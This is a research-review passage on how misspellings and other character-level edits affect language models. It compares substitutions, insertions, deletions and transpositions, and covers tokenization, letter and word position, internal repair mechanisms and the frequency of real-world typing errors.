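Tao and colleagues found that replacing characters harmed nine sentence-embedding models more than removing words did. These models turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. On a similarity test, they kept 87% to 89% of their score on unaltered text when 10% of words were removed, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced.

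Token-edit distance is only part of the cause, however. When removing words and changing characters altered the same number of tokens, removing words moved a model's representation of the text about three times as far. A misspelt word usually keeps some clues to its meaning, which are lost when the word is removed.

The character noise in this study is mainly substitution, so the distances above can't rank the edit types. Tao and colleagues also tried deletions and transpositions on the nine models, but for these they report how much the models differ from one another. The spread was 14% for substitutions and 19% for each of the other two. A wide spread means the errors harm some models much more than others, but the average harm could still be small.

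### Which pieces survive

The number of changed tokens says nothing about which ones remain. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, sorted misspellings into classes by comparing the tokens before and after the error:

| Class | What happens | Example | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | A word loses its only token | taaasty | tasty | ta, aa, sty |
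| Complete | A word loses all of its several tokens | stunn | s, tun | stu, nn |
| Partial | Some tokens survive | efeectiveness | effect, iveness | efe, ect, iveness |
| Additive | All tokens survive and new ones join them | hilariousss | hil, ario, us | hil, ario, us, s, s |
| Missing | Tokens disappear and no new ones appear | insstantial | ins, ub, stan, tial | ins, stan, tial |

("Intact" describes the original word, which the vocabulary stores whole.)

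Each type of edit changes a word's length differently, which limits the classes of misspelling it can produce. Additive misspellings contain all the original tokens plus at least one more, so only insertions can produce them. A single inserted letter counts as additive only if it becomes its own token, like the extra s in "robustnesss". Misspellings in the missing class contain only some of the original tokens, so only deletions can produce them. Substitutions keep the length the same and always destroy at least one original token.

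Insertions therefore have a way of being mild that substitutions lack. To see how much it matters, Li and colleagues asked BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, whether single words were positive or negative. They used only words that the model classified correctly when spelt properly:

| Class | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 56% | 66% | 61% |
| Complete | 65% | 60% | 63% |
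| Partial | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| Additive | 91% | 95% | 93% |

Random guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so a model that loses every original token retains little of the word's meaning. Extra tokens did more harm in the middle of a word, where BERT's accuracy was 74%, than at the end, where it was 91%.

Some of the misspellings were keyboard substitutions and transpositions that a program made in the inner letters of words. The others were words with repeated letters, such as "crazzzzzy", from a collection of tweets. Depending on the model, 36% to 46% of the substitutions and transpositions were intact, 12% to 14% were complete, 42% to 49% were partial and none were additive. Of the words with repeated letters, 22% to 31% were additive, but 61% to 70% were intact. People may mostly stretch common words such as "bad", which tend to be single tokens, so the gap between the two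 sets of percentages may reflect differences in the words as well as in the type of edit. Li and colleagues counted substitutions and transpositions together and did not test ordinary deletions.

If surviving tokens were the main reason that insertions are mild, a doubled letter should do less harm than a wrong one. Li and colleagues checked this on film reviews, this time limiting the repeated letters to one:

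| Noise | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 85% | 92% |
| Keyboard substitution | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Transposition | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Repeated letter | 63% | 70% | 65% |

Repeated letters did as much harm on average as keyboard substitutions, and more than transpositions. In a second test, on news stories, the three kinds of noise gave nearly equal scores. The classes predict well what happens to one word once its tokens are known, but they don't predict the ranking of edit types. A likely reason is that doubling a letter inside a common word removes its only token, as a substitution does.

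### Short tokens and misleading tokens

A typing error usually does two things at once: it breaks a word into shorter tokens, and it changes the letters. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, another version of the mathematics study in the previous section, separated the two. They gave models correctly spelt problems with every character as its own token, so that "the" became "t", "h" and "e". These are the shares of problems solved:

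| Model | Normal tokens | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

Breaking up every word lowered Qwen3-30B's score by only 2.7 points. Four errors in 30% of words lowered it by 46 points, even though most of the text was intact. Large models can evidently process words in pieces as long as the letters are right.

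Small models are much worse at reading text split into single characters, and the smallest Qwen3 model lost more than half its score. Broken tokens may therefore account for more of the damage in small models, including those of the BERT generation, than in large ones. The test may also understate the effect of a single broken word, because a model can adjust to the regular pattern of a fully split text, and one stray misspelling has no such pattern.

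The other experiment concerns the inserted letter A, which cut Qwen3-30B's score to 3.2%, lower than two As did. If the tokenizer merges each A with the letter beside it, "cAaAtA" might become the tokens "cA", "aA" and "tA", and the model would not receive the letters of "cat" separately.

Zhuo and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing every character in the same text to be its own token. One A then no longer did more harm than two. The harm had come from tokens that hid the real letters. If the number of tokens had been the problem, this change should have made things worse, because it split the text into more of them.

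Ordinary typing errors can also create misleading tokens, like the "elf" in "develfopment". None of these studies reports how often each edit type produces such tokens, so we can't rank the edit types on this basis.

### Models that read letters

Models that take in text one letter or byte at a time can also help test whether broken tokens cause most of the damage, because a misspelling can't break their tokens. If broken tokens are the main cause, misspellings should harm these models much less. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that builds each word from its letters. Its developers reported in 2020 that it was more robust to misspellings, as Li and colleagues note.

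Tao and colleagues gave CANINE, a model that reads characters, the same additional training as three models that read word pieces. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text in the similarity test, while the other three kept 53% on average. All four did about equally well when words were missing.

Reading characters thus avoided about a third of the loss (30% instead of 47%). The remaining two-thirds can't come from broken tokens, since CANINE doesn't use tokens. The estimate is rough because the four models' earlier training on general text also differed.

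The ranking of edit types changes little in models that read letters or bytes. In Moradi and Samwald's test, insertions hurt ELMo, which builds words from letters, the least, as they did the transformers. In the Korean test, the edit types ranked the same for the model that reads letters as for the one that reads word pieces. In *TokSuite*, keyboard errors hurt the byte-level model more than deletions did, as they also did on average across all fourteen models. Each comparison is small, but together they are the best evidence that most of the difference between edit types has a cause other than tokenization.

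Some newer byte-level models bring back a form of grouping. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta introduced in 2024, joins bytes into patches of varying length and starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. A wrong letter can therefore still change how the model groups the letters around it.

### Equal fragmentation, unequal harm

Larger and more recent models show the same limit of the explanation. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* compares keyboard substitutions with transpositions by making one error in each of 10% of the words. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 2026, with its extended reasoning switched off:

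| Task | Open models: clean | Substitution | Transposition | GPT-5.4: clean | Substitution | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| Physical common sense | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 95% | 79% | 88% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 83% | 77% | 86% |
| School mathematics | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 97% | 93% | 82% |

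On the first three tasks, the open models lost about as many points with substitutions as with transpositions, while GPT-5.4 lost an average of 11 with substitutions and about 2 with transpositions. In mathematics, transpositions did more harm. The open models lost 24 points with transpositions and 13 with substitutions, and GPT-5.4 lost 15 and 4. Switching on extended reasoning did not reduce GPT-5.4's losses in mathematics, which were then 23 points with transpositions and 9 with substitutions. The GPT-5.4 scores come from only 100 questions per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

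Fragmentation, the degree to which errors break up tokens, doesn't account for this reversal. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, transpositions caused slightly more fragmentation than keyboard substitutions in both the yes/no questions and mathematics. The model scored 89% with either type on the yes/no questions, but in mathematics it scored 79% with transpositions and 90% with substitutions. Errors that imitate faulty scanning, such as 0 for O, caused the most fragmentation, yet the model still scored 91% in mathematics, close to its score of 95% without errors.

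*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* attributes the mild effect of scanning errors to the fragments they produce, which follow patterns that models have learned. Another possible explanation is that types of error differ in how they affect numbers. When a transposition hit a number in a mathematics problem, a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it hit only other words. Turning 12 into 21 leaves a valid number, so the model has no sign that anything is wrong. Keyboard and scanning errors may have done less harm in mathematics because they changed fewer numbers, or turned them into something that is obviously not a number. This is a guess, because the 77% and 33% figures cover only transpositions.

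The direct evidence that fragmentation causes the damage is weaker than it first appears. In a controlled test on 500 mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% on clean text. It scored 66.2% with extra neutral words and 64.2% with keyboard substitutions that gave the same number of tokens, a difference of ten problems. Transpositions caused the same fragmentation as substitutions, but the model scored 68.2% with them, barely below its clean score. In the main experiment, the same model at the same typo rate had scored 51.8% with substitutions and 42.0% with transpositions. It is unclear why the controlled test reversed this order and shrank both effects.

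A statistical analysis of 4,160 answers links fragmentation more firmly to failure. The odds that a correct answer became wrong nearly doubled with an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation. But the analysis combines typo rates from 5% to 30%, and a higher rate both increases fragmentation and damages more words, so some of the link would appear even if fragmentation itself did no harm.

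### Where the attention goes

In a transformer, each token draws information from earlier tokens in proportions, called attention, that add up to 1. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* measures how much of this attention goes to the damaged tokens. At a typo rate of 10%, their share in Llama 3.1 8B was 7.7% with keyboard substitutions and 10.1% with transpositions. In Qwen3.5-9B, it was 24.1% with substitutions and 30.7% with transpositions. Transpositions drew more attention than keyboard substitutions in all four open models.

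The amount of diverted attention doesn't predict the harm, however. Llama 3.1 8B diverted more attention on the yes/no questions than on mathematics but lost far less accuracy. Transpositions also drew more attention than substitutions on tasks where transpositions did no more harm.

Forcing a model to pay less attention to unusual tokens lowered its mathematics score by up to 31 points, so the damaged pieces evidently still carry useful information. The researchers then ran each model on text with transpositions and replaced its attention pattern, its numerical representations of the tokens, or both with those computed from the clean text.

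Restoring only the attention made the scores worse, significantly so in three of the four models. Restoring only the token representations helped significantly in one model. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Correct attention evidently helps only if the token representations are also correct. This agrees with the experiment on the letter A, where the content of the tokens mattered more than their number.

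### How models repair words

Models undo some of the damage themselves. Zhuo and colleagues found that when Qwen3-30B rewrote problems full of invisible characters, it produced whole words such as "the" as single tokens instead of copying the letters one by one. This suggests that it had recognised the words before it started to write.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looks for the parts of a model that handle typos. The model has to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". Each definition comes in three versions: clean, misspelt with an inserted letter or digit, and correctly spelt but split into as many tokens as the misspelt version. For example, the misspelling "youneg" might be split into "you" and "neg", and the correctly spelt "young" into "y" and "oung".

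A neuron here is a single value that the model calculates within a layer. Its typo score is its average activity on misspelt text minus its activity on the clean or split text, whichever is higher. A neuron that merely responds to extra tokens therefore gets a low score. The researchers switched off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores in three Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Clean text | Typo neurons off | Misspelt text | Typo neurons off |
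|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the scores by at most 2 points. The typo neurons therefore matter, but about equally for clean and misspelt text. Models seem to handle misspellings with the same mechanisms they use for ordinary words.

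The search for special attention heads, the units that direct attention within each layer, was less successful. In the two larger models, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off the ones that responded most to typos. All the errors in this study were insertions, so it does not compare edit types.

Undoing an error's effects inside a model works better before the last third of its layers. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong only because of an error and restored one layer at a time to the values it had without the error. This corrected about 73% of the answers for layers in the first third of the model, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last.

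That method needs the clean text, which a model in ordinary use doesn't have. In smaller models, the researchers therefore trained adapters, small additions to a few layers, to compensate for errors. Adapters in the early layers that the first method had identified lowered mathematics scores the most. Labiosa and colleagues argue that a change near the input disturbs all the later layers, even on clean text. They recommend placing adapters in the deepest layers, although the gains over no adapter were small.

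### How much each edit type changes inside a model

Labiosa and colleagues also provide one of the few internal comparisons of edit types. They average a layer's values over all the tokens of a text, once for the clean version (h) and once for the misspelt version (h′), and calculate

divergence = 1 − cos(h, h′)

The result is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they move apart. At the last layer, on mathematics problems, the divergences were:

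| Model | Insertion | Keyboard substitution | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The error types ranked in the same order in both models, with insertions changing the internal state least and transpositions changing it most. The number of possible originals predicts the result for insertions but not for transpositions. However, a transposition moves two characters, so it may have had more effect because it was a larger error. The test did not include deletions.

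A larger internal change doesn't always mean more wrong answers. Llama's divergences were four to five times as large as Phi's, yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers and Phi kept only 60% to 72%. A similar mismatch appears across model sizes. Tao and colleagues measured how far random substitutions shifted the next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the shift grew from 0.31 with 3 billion parameters to 0.36 with 72 billion, although larger models usually lose fewer correct answers. Internal divergence can therefore show which edit type disturbs a given model most, but accuracy has to be measured separately.

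*How Perturbations Propagate* compares the text that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, writes after clean input with what it writes after input containing keyboard or unrestricted substitutions. The difference is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With 5% of characters replaced, it was 0.51 for keyboard substitutions and 0.54 for unrestricted ones. With 30% replaced, it was 0.80 and 0.88.

This fits the prediction that keyboard substitutions are easier to undo because each has fewer possible originals. But the unrestricted substitutions also included digits, capital letters and punctuation marks, which may disrupt a word more than a wrong lowercase letter does.

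A second measure, the average of −log p, gives a different order at high noise levels. Here p is the probability the model gives to each next token, so a higher value means worse predictions. With half of the characters replaced, the average was 6.96 for keyboard substitutions and 6.73 for unrestricted ones. With only 30% replaced, the average for unrestricted substitutions was 7.21, so by this measure GPT-2 did better on the more heavily damaged text. This may be because heavily damaged text breaks into many short tokens, some of which are easy to predict.

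## Which word, which letter, which part of the sentence

Which word contains the error can matter far more than the type of edit. When Sun and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews, one error in an important word lowered accuracy by 24 points, compared with 1 point for an error in an unimportant word. The error's position within the word also matters, at least for weaker models. Little is known yet about whether errors do more harm early or late in a sentence.

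Many tests don't separate the effects of which word contains the error, which letter is wrong, and where the word falls in the sentence. In "Who wrote Emma?", a wrong first letter damages the word that shows what kind of answer is wanted, and the error is also at the start of both the word and the sentence. If the model then answers wrongly, the tester can't tell which of the three factors caused it.

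### How much the choice of word matters

Sun and colleagues chose words by their gradients. Let L measure how wrong the model's answer is, let y be the right answer, and let wᵢ be the vector (list of numbers) that represents the i-th token. The gradient for that token is

G(wᵢ) = ∂L(wᵢ, y) / ∂wᵢ

If the vector shifts by a small amount δ, L rises by at most about ‖G(wᵢ)‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector. Sun and colleagues call the word with the longest gradient informative and the word with the shortest uninformative. These are BERT's scores after one error:

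| Word with the error | Film reviews, accuracy | Questions, exact match | Questions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Uninformative | 91.7 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Random | 86.1 | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| Informative | 69.0 | 23.6 | 45.9 |

In the second task, BERT had to find answers in a passage, and the errors were in the questions. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, the choice of word changed the score by up to 22.7 points on film reviews and 18.2 on questions. In Moradi and Samwald's test with random errors, the mildest and most harmful edit types were only 1.7 points apart on average. Comparing these results exaggerates how much more the choice of word matters than the edit type, because Sun and colleagues tried a list of misspellings for each chosen word. The search by Pruthi and colleagues is a closer match, and there the edit types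 were 17.9 points apart.

The type of edit also makes little difference when the word is uninformative. On film reviews, searching over every type of misspelling of such words lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the differences between types must have been small.

In question answering, even an error in an uninformative word nearly halved the exact-match score. This may be because the gradient predicts the effect of small shifts, while a misspelling can replace a word's tokens altogether. Questions are also short, so they may contain few unnecessary words.

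The gradient partly reflects weaknesses specific to BERT. When Sun and colleagues tested two older networks on the same misspelt reviews, one error in an informative word lowered the networks' accuracy by only about 6 points. Those words, or the particular misspellings, evidently affected BERT more than the other models.

With many errors, misspelling random words became more damaging than misspelling informative ones. Ten errors lowered accuracy to 39.3% when placed in random words, but only to 53.0% when placed in informative words. The search for informative words kept selecting words it had already misspelt, so extra errors soon stopped lowering accuracy.

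People noticed different errors from the ones that harmed BERT. Ten people checked 100 sentences for typing errors, spending three seconds on each. With one error per sentence, they noticed it in an average of 15.9 sentences when it was in an informative word, 19.8 when the word was uninformative and 20.0 when the word was chosen at random. Sun and colleagues suggest that errors in very common words stand out. For example, changing "it's" to "ut's" looks odd to a person but did not change BERT's answer.

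With up to five errors, the numbers were 18.8, 41.3 and 45.6. This larger gap is harder to interpret because the search stopped once BERT's answer changed and often returned to the same word, so sentences with errors in informative words probably contained fewer misspelt words to notice.

### Random errors in important words

*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) tested how the choice of misspelt word matters, without searching for harmful misspellings. It studied a BERT-based search engine that turns the query and each passage into separate vectors and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Because the engine processes the query separately, it can't use the passages to work out what a misspelt word should be.

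The researchers put random errors of mixed types into web queries, which averaged six words, and into longer questions about Wikipedia. In one setting, the errors could affect any word. In another, they avoided very common words such as "the". In a third, they affected only phrases that also appeared in the correct passage, such as "president of the united states".

| Words with errors | Web queries | Wikipedia questions |
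|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 67.3 |
| Any | 15.1 | 49.5 |
| All but very common words | 11.8 | 40.6 |
| Phrases shared with the passage | 10.5 | 38.9 |

The score for web queries is the average of 100 divided by the rank of the correct passage, counting zero when that passage is not in the top ten. The score for Wikipedia questions is the percentage with an answer in the first five passages.

Random errors lowered the search engine's score on web queries by 46%, and errors in the shared phrases lowered it by 63%. Which word the error falls in therefore matters for ordinary random errors too, though less than the gradient-based search results suggest. A random error in a short query already has a good chance of hitting an important word.

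Word frequency explains part of the difference. The rarer the misspelt word was in the training queries, the worse the search results became, and the shared phrases often contained names, which tend to be rare. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also tried removing misspelt words from the query. This worked well for unimportant words, but it was better to keep important ones, evidently because even a misspelt name gives the model useful information.

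More recent models show a similar effect in mathematics. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* added an irrelevant sentence to school problems, then put transpositions either in the text needed for the answer or in an equally long irrelevant part. Averaged over four open models, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the transpositions were in the needed text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant part. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 25.0 points), though part of it probably comes from transposed numbers.

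### First, middle and last letters

Most evidence on letter position comes from scrambled words rather than single edits. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, asked models to restore news sentences after scrambling their words. They measured the recovery rate, the share of the edit distance between the scrambled and original sentences that the model removed:

| Model | First and last letters kept | First letter kept | No letters kept |
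|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.2% | 80.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.9% | 46.2% | Below 0 |

A negative rate means the model's version was further from the original than the scrambled text was. Outer letters made almost no difference to GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, but a large difference to Llama 2.

The columns cover different words, however. Keeping the first and last letters in place leaves words of up to three letters intact, while scrambling everything also affects words such as "on". Cao and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they scrambled the same words in four ways, each time keeping two letters in place. Models generally did worst when the two letters were random, better when one was the last letter, better still when one was the first, and best when they were the first and last. The exception was a question-answering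 test in which the four results were close together.

The first letter therefore seems to matter more than the last, and both seem to matter more than a typical inner letter. But results from scrambled words don't measure how much harm one wrong first letter does, because a scrambled word usually has several letters out of place.

Experiments with BERT also suggest that the outer letters matter more than the inner ones. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) trained one BERT model on clean text, one on text with the inner letters of words reordered, and one on text with all the letters reordered. Reordering the inner letters preserved most of the information, and longer training could make up some of the loss, while reordering all the letters destroyed some information. Few words differ only in the order of their inner letters, as "form" and "from" do, and context usually shows which one is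 meant. But two of these models learned from scrambled text, so the experiment shows what a model can learn to do without, which may differ from what confuses a model trained on ordinary text.

People are also most sensitive to the start of a word. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences containing words with transposed letters. Errors like "rpoblem" slowed them most, followed by "problme" and then "porblem", although they still answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly. This is partly because a letter next to a space is easier to see than one with letters on both sides, which can't apply to a model that receives text as tokens.

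Models may depend on first letters for other reasons. An error at the start of a word is less likely to leave any of the word's tokens intact. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) found that people drop letters far more often towards the end of a word, so training text may also contain fewer misspelt beginnings. Training on misspelt text does seem to matter. After Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on text with transpositions that left first letters alone, it became much better at restoring scrambled words whose first letters were in place.

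### What tests miss when they protect the outer letters

A test that never changes a word's first or last letter excludes two of the nine letters in "beautiful", two of the five in "apple" and two of the four in "like". If errors in the outer letters do more harm than errors in the inner letters, the test underestimates the average damage, especially in short words.

The rule can also distort the ranking of edit types when it applies to deletions but not to substitutions, as in Moradi and Samwald's test. Suppose that both types do equal harm at the same place, and that an error in an outer letter does r times as much harm as one in an inner letter. If deletions lower the score by d points, substitutions in five-letter words should lower it by

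d × (3 + 2r) / 5

In the question-classification test, deletions lowered the transformers' scores by 14.0 points and substitutions by 15.5. The formula matches these figures if r is 1.27, meaning that errors in outer letters are 27% more harmful than errors in inner ones. Letter position alone could therefore explain why substitutions looked worse on that task. On the tasks where deletions looked worse, the rule may have made them seem less harmful than they are.

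Protecting a word's outer letters can make a worst-case search understate a model's weakness, by an amount that depends on the model. Pruthi and colleagues' restrictions, which include this rule, hid little of the weakness of BERT without a defence. The attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues still succeeded on nearly every review under them, and needed 1.86 edits on average, compared with 1.47 without the restrictions.

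The restrictions hid much more of the model's weakness when it had a defence against misspellings. One defence groups similar words into clusters and gives BERT the cluster instead of the word. Under all the restrictions, which protected first and last letters, the attack succeeded on only 1.0% of reviews, which would make this defence look almost perfect. The success rate rose to 71.7% when the attack could also change last letters, and to 88.9% when it could change first letters instead.

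### Early and late words

There seems to be no published test that moves the same typing error to different places in a sentence and compares model accuracy. How models process text suggests that an error's position could matter, but differently for different models.

BERT and similar encoders can use the words on both sides of a token to interpret it. Most current large language models process text from left to right and can use only the words before it. In "The acress thanked the audience", a left-to-right model has only "The" as context when it reaches the misspelling. In "The audience thanked the acress", it also has "audience", which points to "actress". An encoder can use "audience" in both sentences.

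This leads to the untested hypothesis that early errors do more harm than late ones in left-to-right models, but not in encoders. The effect may be small, because the model can combine the misspelt word with the context that follows it when processing later tokens. A model that restates the problem before solving it, as Qwen3-30B usually did in Zhuo and colleagues' test, has also read the whole text before it starts the restatement.

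Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, provide some evidence against the hypothesis. They scrambled the inner letters of words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example. They compared the vector for the last token of the scrambled word with the vector for the original at each layer of three Llama models. The closer the two vectors were, the better the model had recovered the word.

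Wei and colleagues found that lightly scrambled words were almost completely recovered by the last layer, and that replacing all the surrounding words with blanks made little difference. A left-to-right model can use only the earlier words when it processes a scrambled one, so an error near the start of a sentence may be only slightly harder to recover from than a later one. But the study used only words of at least ten letters and kept their outer letters in place. Such words may be recognisable by themselves, while "acress" needs context.

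*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* suggests a larger role for context. In all the models it examined, many of the neurons that responded to typos were in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests models combine information from the wider text. In the three Gemma 2 models, more of these neurons were active in the early middle layers when the model answered correctly despite the typo. This evidence is indirect because the study did not vary where the typos appeared.

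David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a typing error changes a model's internal state most at the damaged token, and that the effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. An error in the last few words of a prompt could therefore disturb the start of the answer more than an earlier one. Early errors have little context before them, which could offset this difference, so early and late errors could do equal harm even if both factors mattered.

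### Errors in the question and in the examples

Prompts have parts with different functions, and errors in some parts hardly matter. Cao and colleagues gave models four worked examples followed by a multiple-choice mathematics question. They scrambled every word either in the problems used as examples or in the question itself:

| Scrambled part | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
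| None | 66.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% |
| Examples | 70.1% | 54.7% | 46.5% |
| Question | 64.2% | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Scrambling the examples did not clearly harm any model, while scrambling the question lowered the two weaker models' scores by 20 points or more. But the question was both the last part of the prompt and the only part the model had to understand, so this test can't show whether the drop came from the question's position or its importance.

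Changing the order of the parts of a prompt would help test the hypothesis about earlier context. If a prompt contains a passage and a misspelt question about it, a left-to-right model can use the passage to interpret the question only if the passage comes first. If the hypothesis is right, the same misspelling should do less harm in that order.

### Separating position from importance

Comparing errors in the first and last thirds of each text wouldn't isolate the effect of position, because the words there also differ in importance. Many English questions begin with a question word, and many mathematics problems end with the quantity to calculate.

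A better test moves the same word. "After the play, the actress signed autographs" and "The actress signed autographs after the play" mean the same, and the question "Who signed autographs?" suits both. The tester can use "acress" in each version and calculate

position effect = (clean − misspelt, early) − (clean − misspelt, late)

Both clean versions are necessary because word order may itself affect accuracy. The target word should not be the first in the text, since many tokenizers treat a word differently when no space comes before it. Adding a neutral sentence at the end would increase the distance between the error and the answer without changing the context before the error.

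If a text can't be rearranged like this, the tester can compare different words at different positions, matched for length, frequency and number of tokens. The words should also be equally important, which the tester can check by removing each one and measuring how far accuracy falls.

The tester would repeat every comparison with all four edit types to find out whether their ranking depends on position. Two positions, two levels of importance and four edit types make 16 conditions. Testing first, middle and last letters separately raises that to 48. Each edit type should affect the same part of the same word, although a transposition always changes two letters.

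In an invented example, an insertion lowers a model's score by 2 points when the word comes late in the sentence and 3 when it comes early, while a deletion lowers it by 4 points late and 9 early. The gap between the two errors grows from 2 points to 6, perhaps because a missing letter is harder to restore without context. A test that placed errors at random would show only the average gap.

Measuring such gaps takes many questions. If two edit types lead to different results on 15% of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.15/n), or 1.2 points for 1,000 questions. About 4,200 questions would reduce it to 0.6 points, which is enough to detect a gap of 1.7 points fairly reliably. Checking whether the gap differs between two positions takes about twice as many questions for the same precision.

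The test with irrelevant sentences in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* covers part of this design, because it varies the importance of the damaged text while keeping the problem and the length the same. It uses only transpositions and does not vary position separately. Researchers could extend it by moving the irrelevant sentence to different places in the problem and repeating the test with insertions, deletions and substitutions.

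## Real typing errors and the synthetic ones that stand in for them

A type of error that causes a model to miss few answers can still do a lot of harm in everyday use if people make it often. In one large set of search queries, the most common type was nearly four times as frequent as the rarest, while the average performance drops that Moradi and Samwald measured for the different types differ by less than two points. With differences like these, the harm each type does in practice depends mainly on how often it occurs.

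### How often people make each error

Researchers can count typing errors in search logs because people who mistype a query often retype it. In *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021) searched 94 million queries from HubSpot, a business-software company, for pairs that the same user had entered close together. The two queries had to differ by one edit, and one had to be at least 15 times as popular as the other. They found 195,665 such pairs.

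Their rules exclude some real errors. To avoid counting unfinished queries as errors, they dropped pairs such as "jac" and "jack", which excludes every error that omits the last letter. They also dropped pairs such as "jimmy" and "jim", which excludes errors that add letters at either end. The shares of deletions and insertions may therefore be too low. Errors that produce another known word, such as "form" for "from", are mostly missing too.

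Typing studies avoid these problems because the researchers know what each person meant to type. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked about 169,000 volunteers to copy 15 English sentences on physical keyboards, and analysed the types of error made by 783 of them. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) ran the same test with 37,370 people on mobile devices.

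| | Substitution | Insertion | Deletion | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 39% | 33% | 18% | 11% |
| Physical keyboards | 53% | 21% | 26% | – |
| Mobile devices | 56% | 11% | 33% | – |

The two typing studies have no category for transpositions. Standard Levenshtein distance counts a transposition as two errors, so some errors in the other columns may be parts of transpositions.

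The physical-keyboard figures also include errors that people noticed and fixed. The three error rates add up to 3.1%, but on average only 1.2% of the characters in the finished sentences were wrong. A model receives only the errors that remain. The mobile figures count only those, and autocorrection had probably removed some errors before the count.

The proportions of each error type vary between typists. Among the fastest tenth of typists on physical keyboards, substitutions made up 46% of errors, compared with 64% among the slowest tenth. Dhakal and colleagues note that in older studies of skilled typists on typewriters, insertions and deletions were more common than substitutions. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which deletions were the most common error among elderly people.

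The mix of error types also depends on the source of the text. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) found that most typing errors in a collection from Twitter were substitutions, insertions and deletions, with relatively few transpositions. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* reports that deletions were the most common type among corrections to code and its documentation on GitHub.

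Test designers have to choose one mix of error types. In MulTypo, the program Zhao and colleagues wrote to generate errors, insertions are the rarest type, at about 15%. They based this on Baba and Suzuki (2012). *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* used keystroke logs to compare the errors people correct while typing with those they leave. In the HubSpot queries, insertions were twice as common as in MulTypo.

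Some misspellings don't fit any of the four types. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) examined collections of human errors and found that the four edit types accounted for 64% of them in Czech, 70% in French and 80% in German. A single transposition was the rarest type in all three languages.

### Where in the word people make them

Kuznetsov and Urdiales found that errors cluster towards the end of search queries, even though their rules had excluded every case of a missing last letter. In the GitHub data, deletions also cluster towards the end of individual words.

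MulTypo imitates this pattern. In "beautiful", it never picks the b, but it has an 8% chance of picking the e and a 17% chance of picking the final l.

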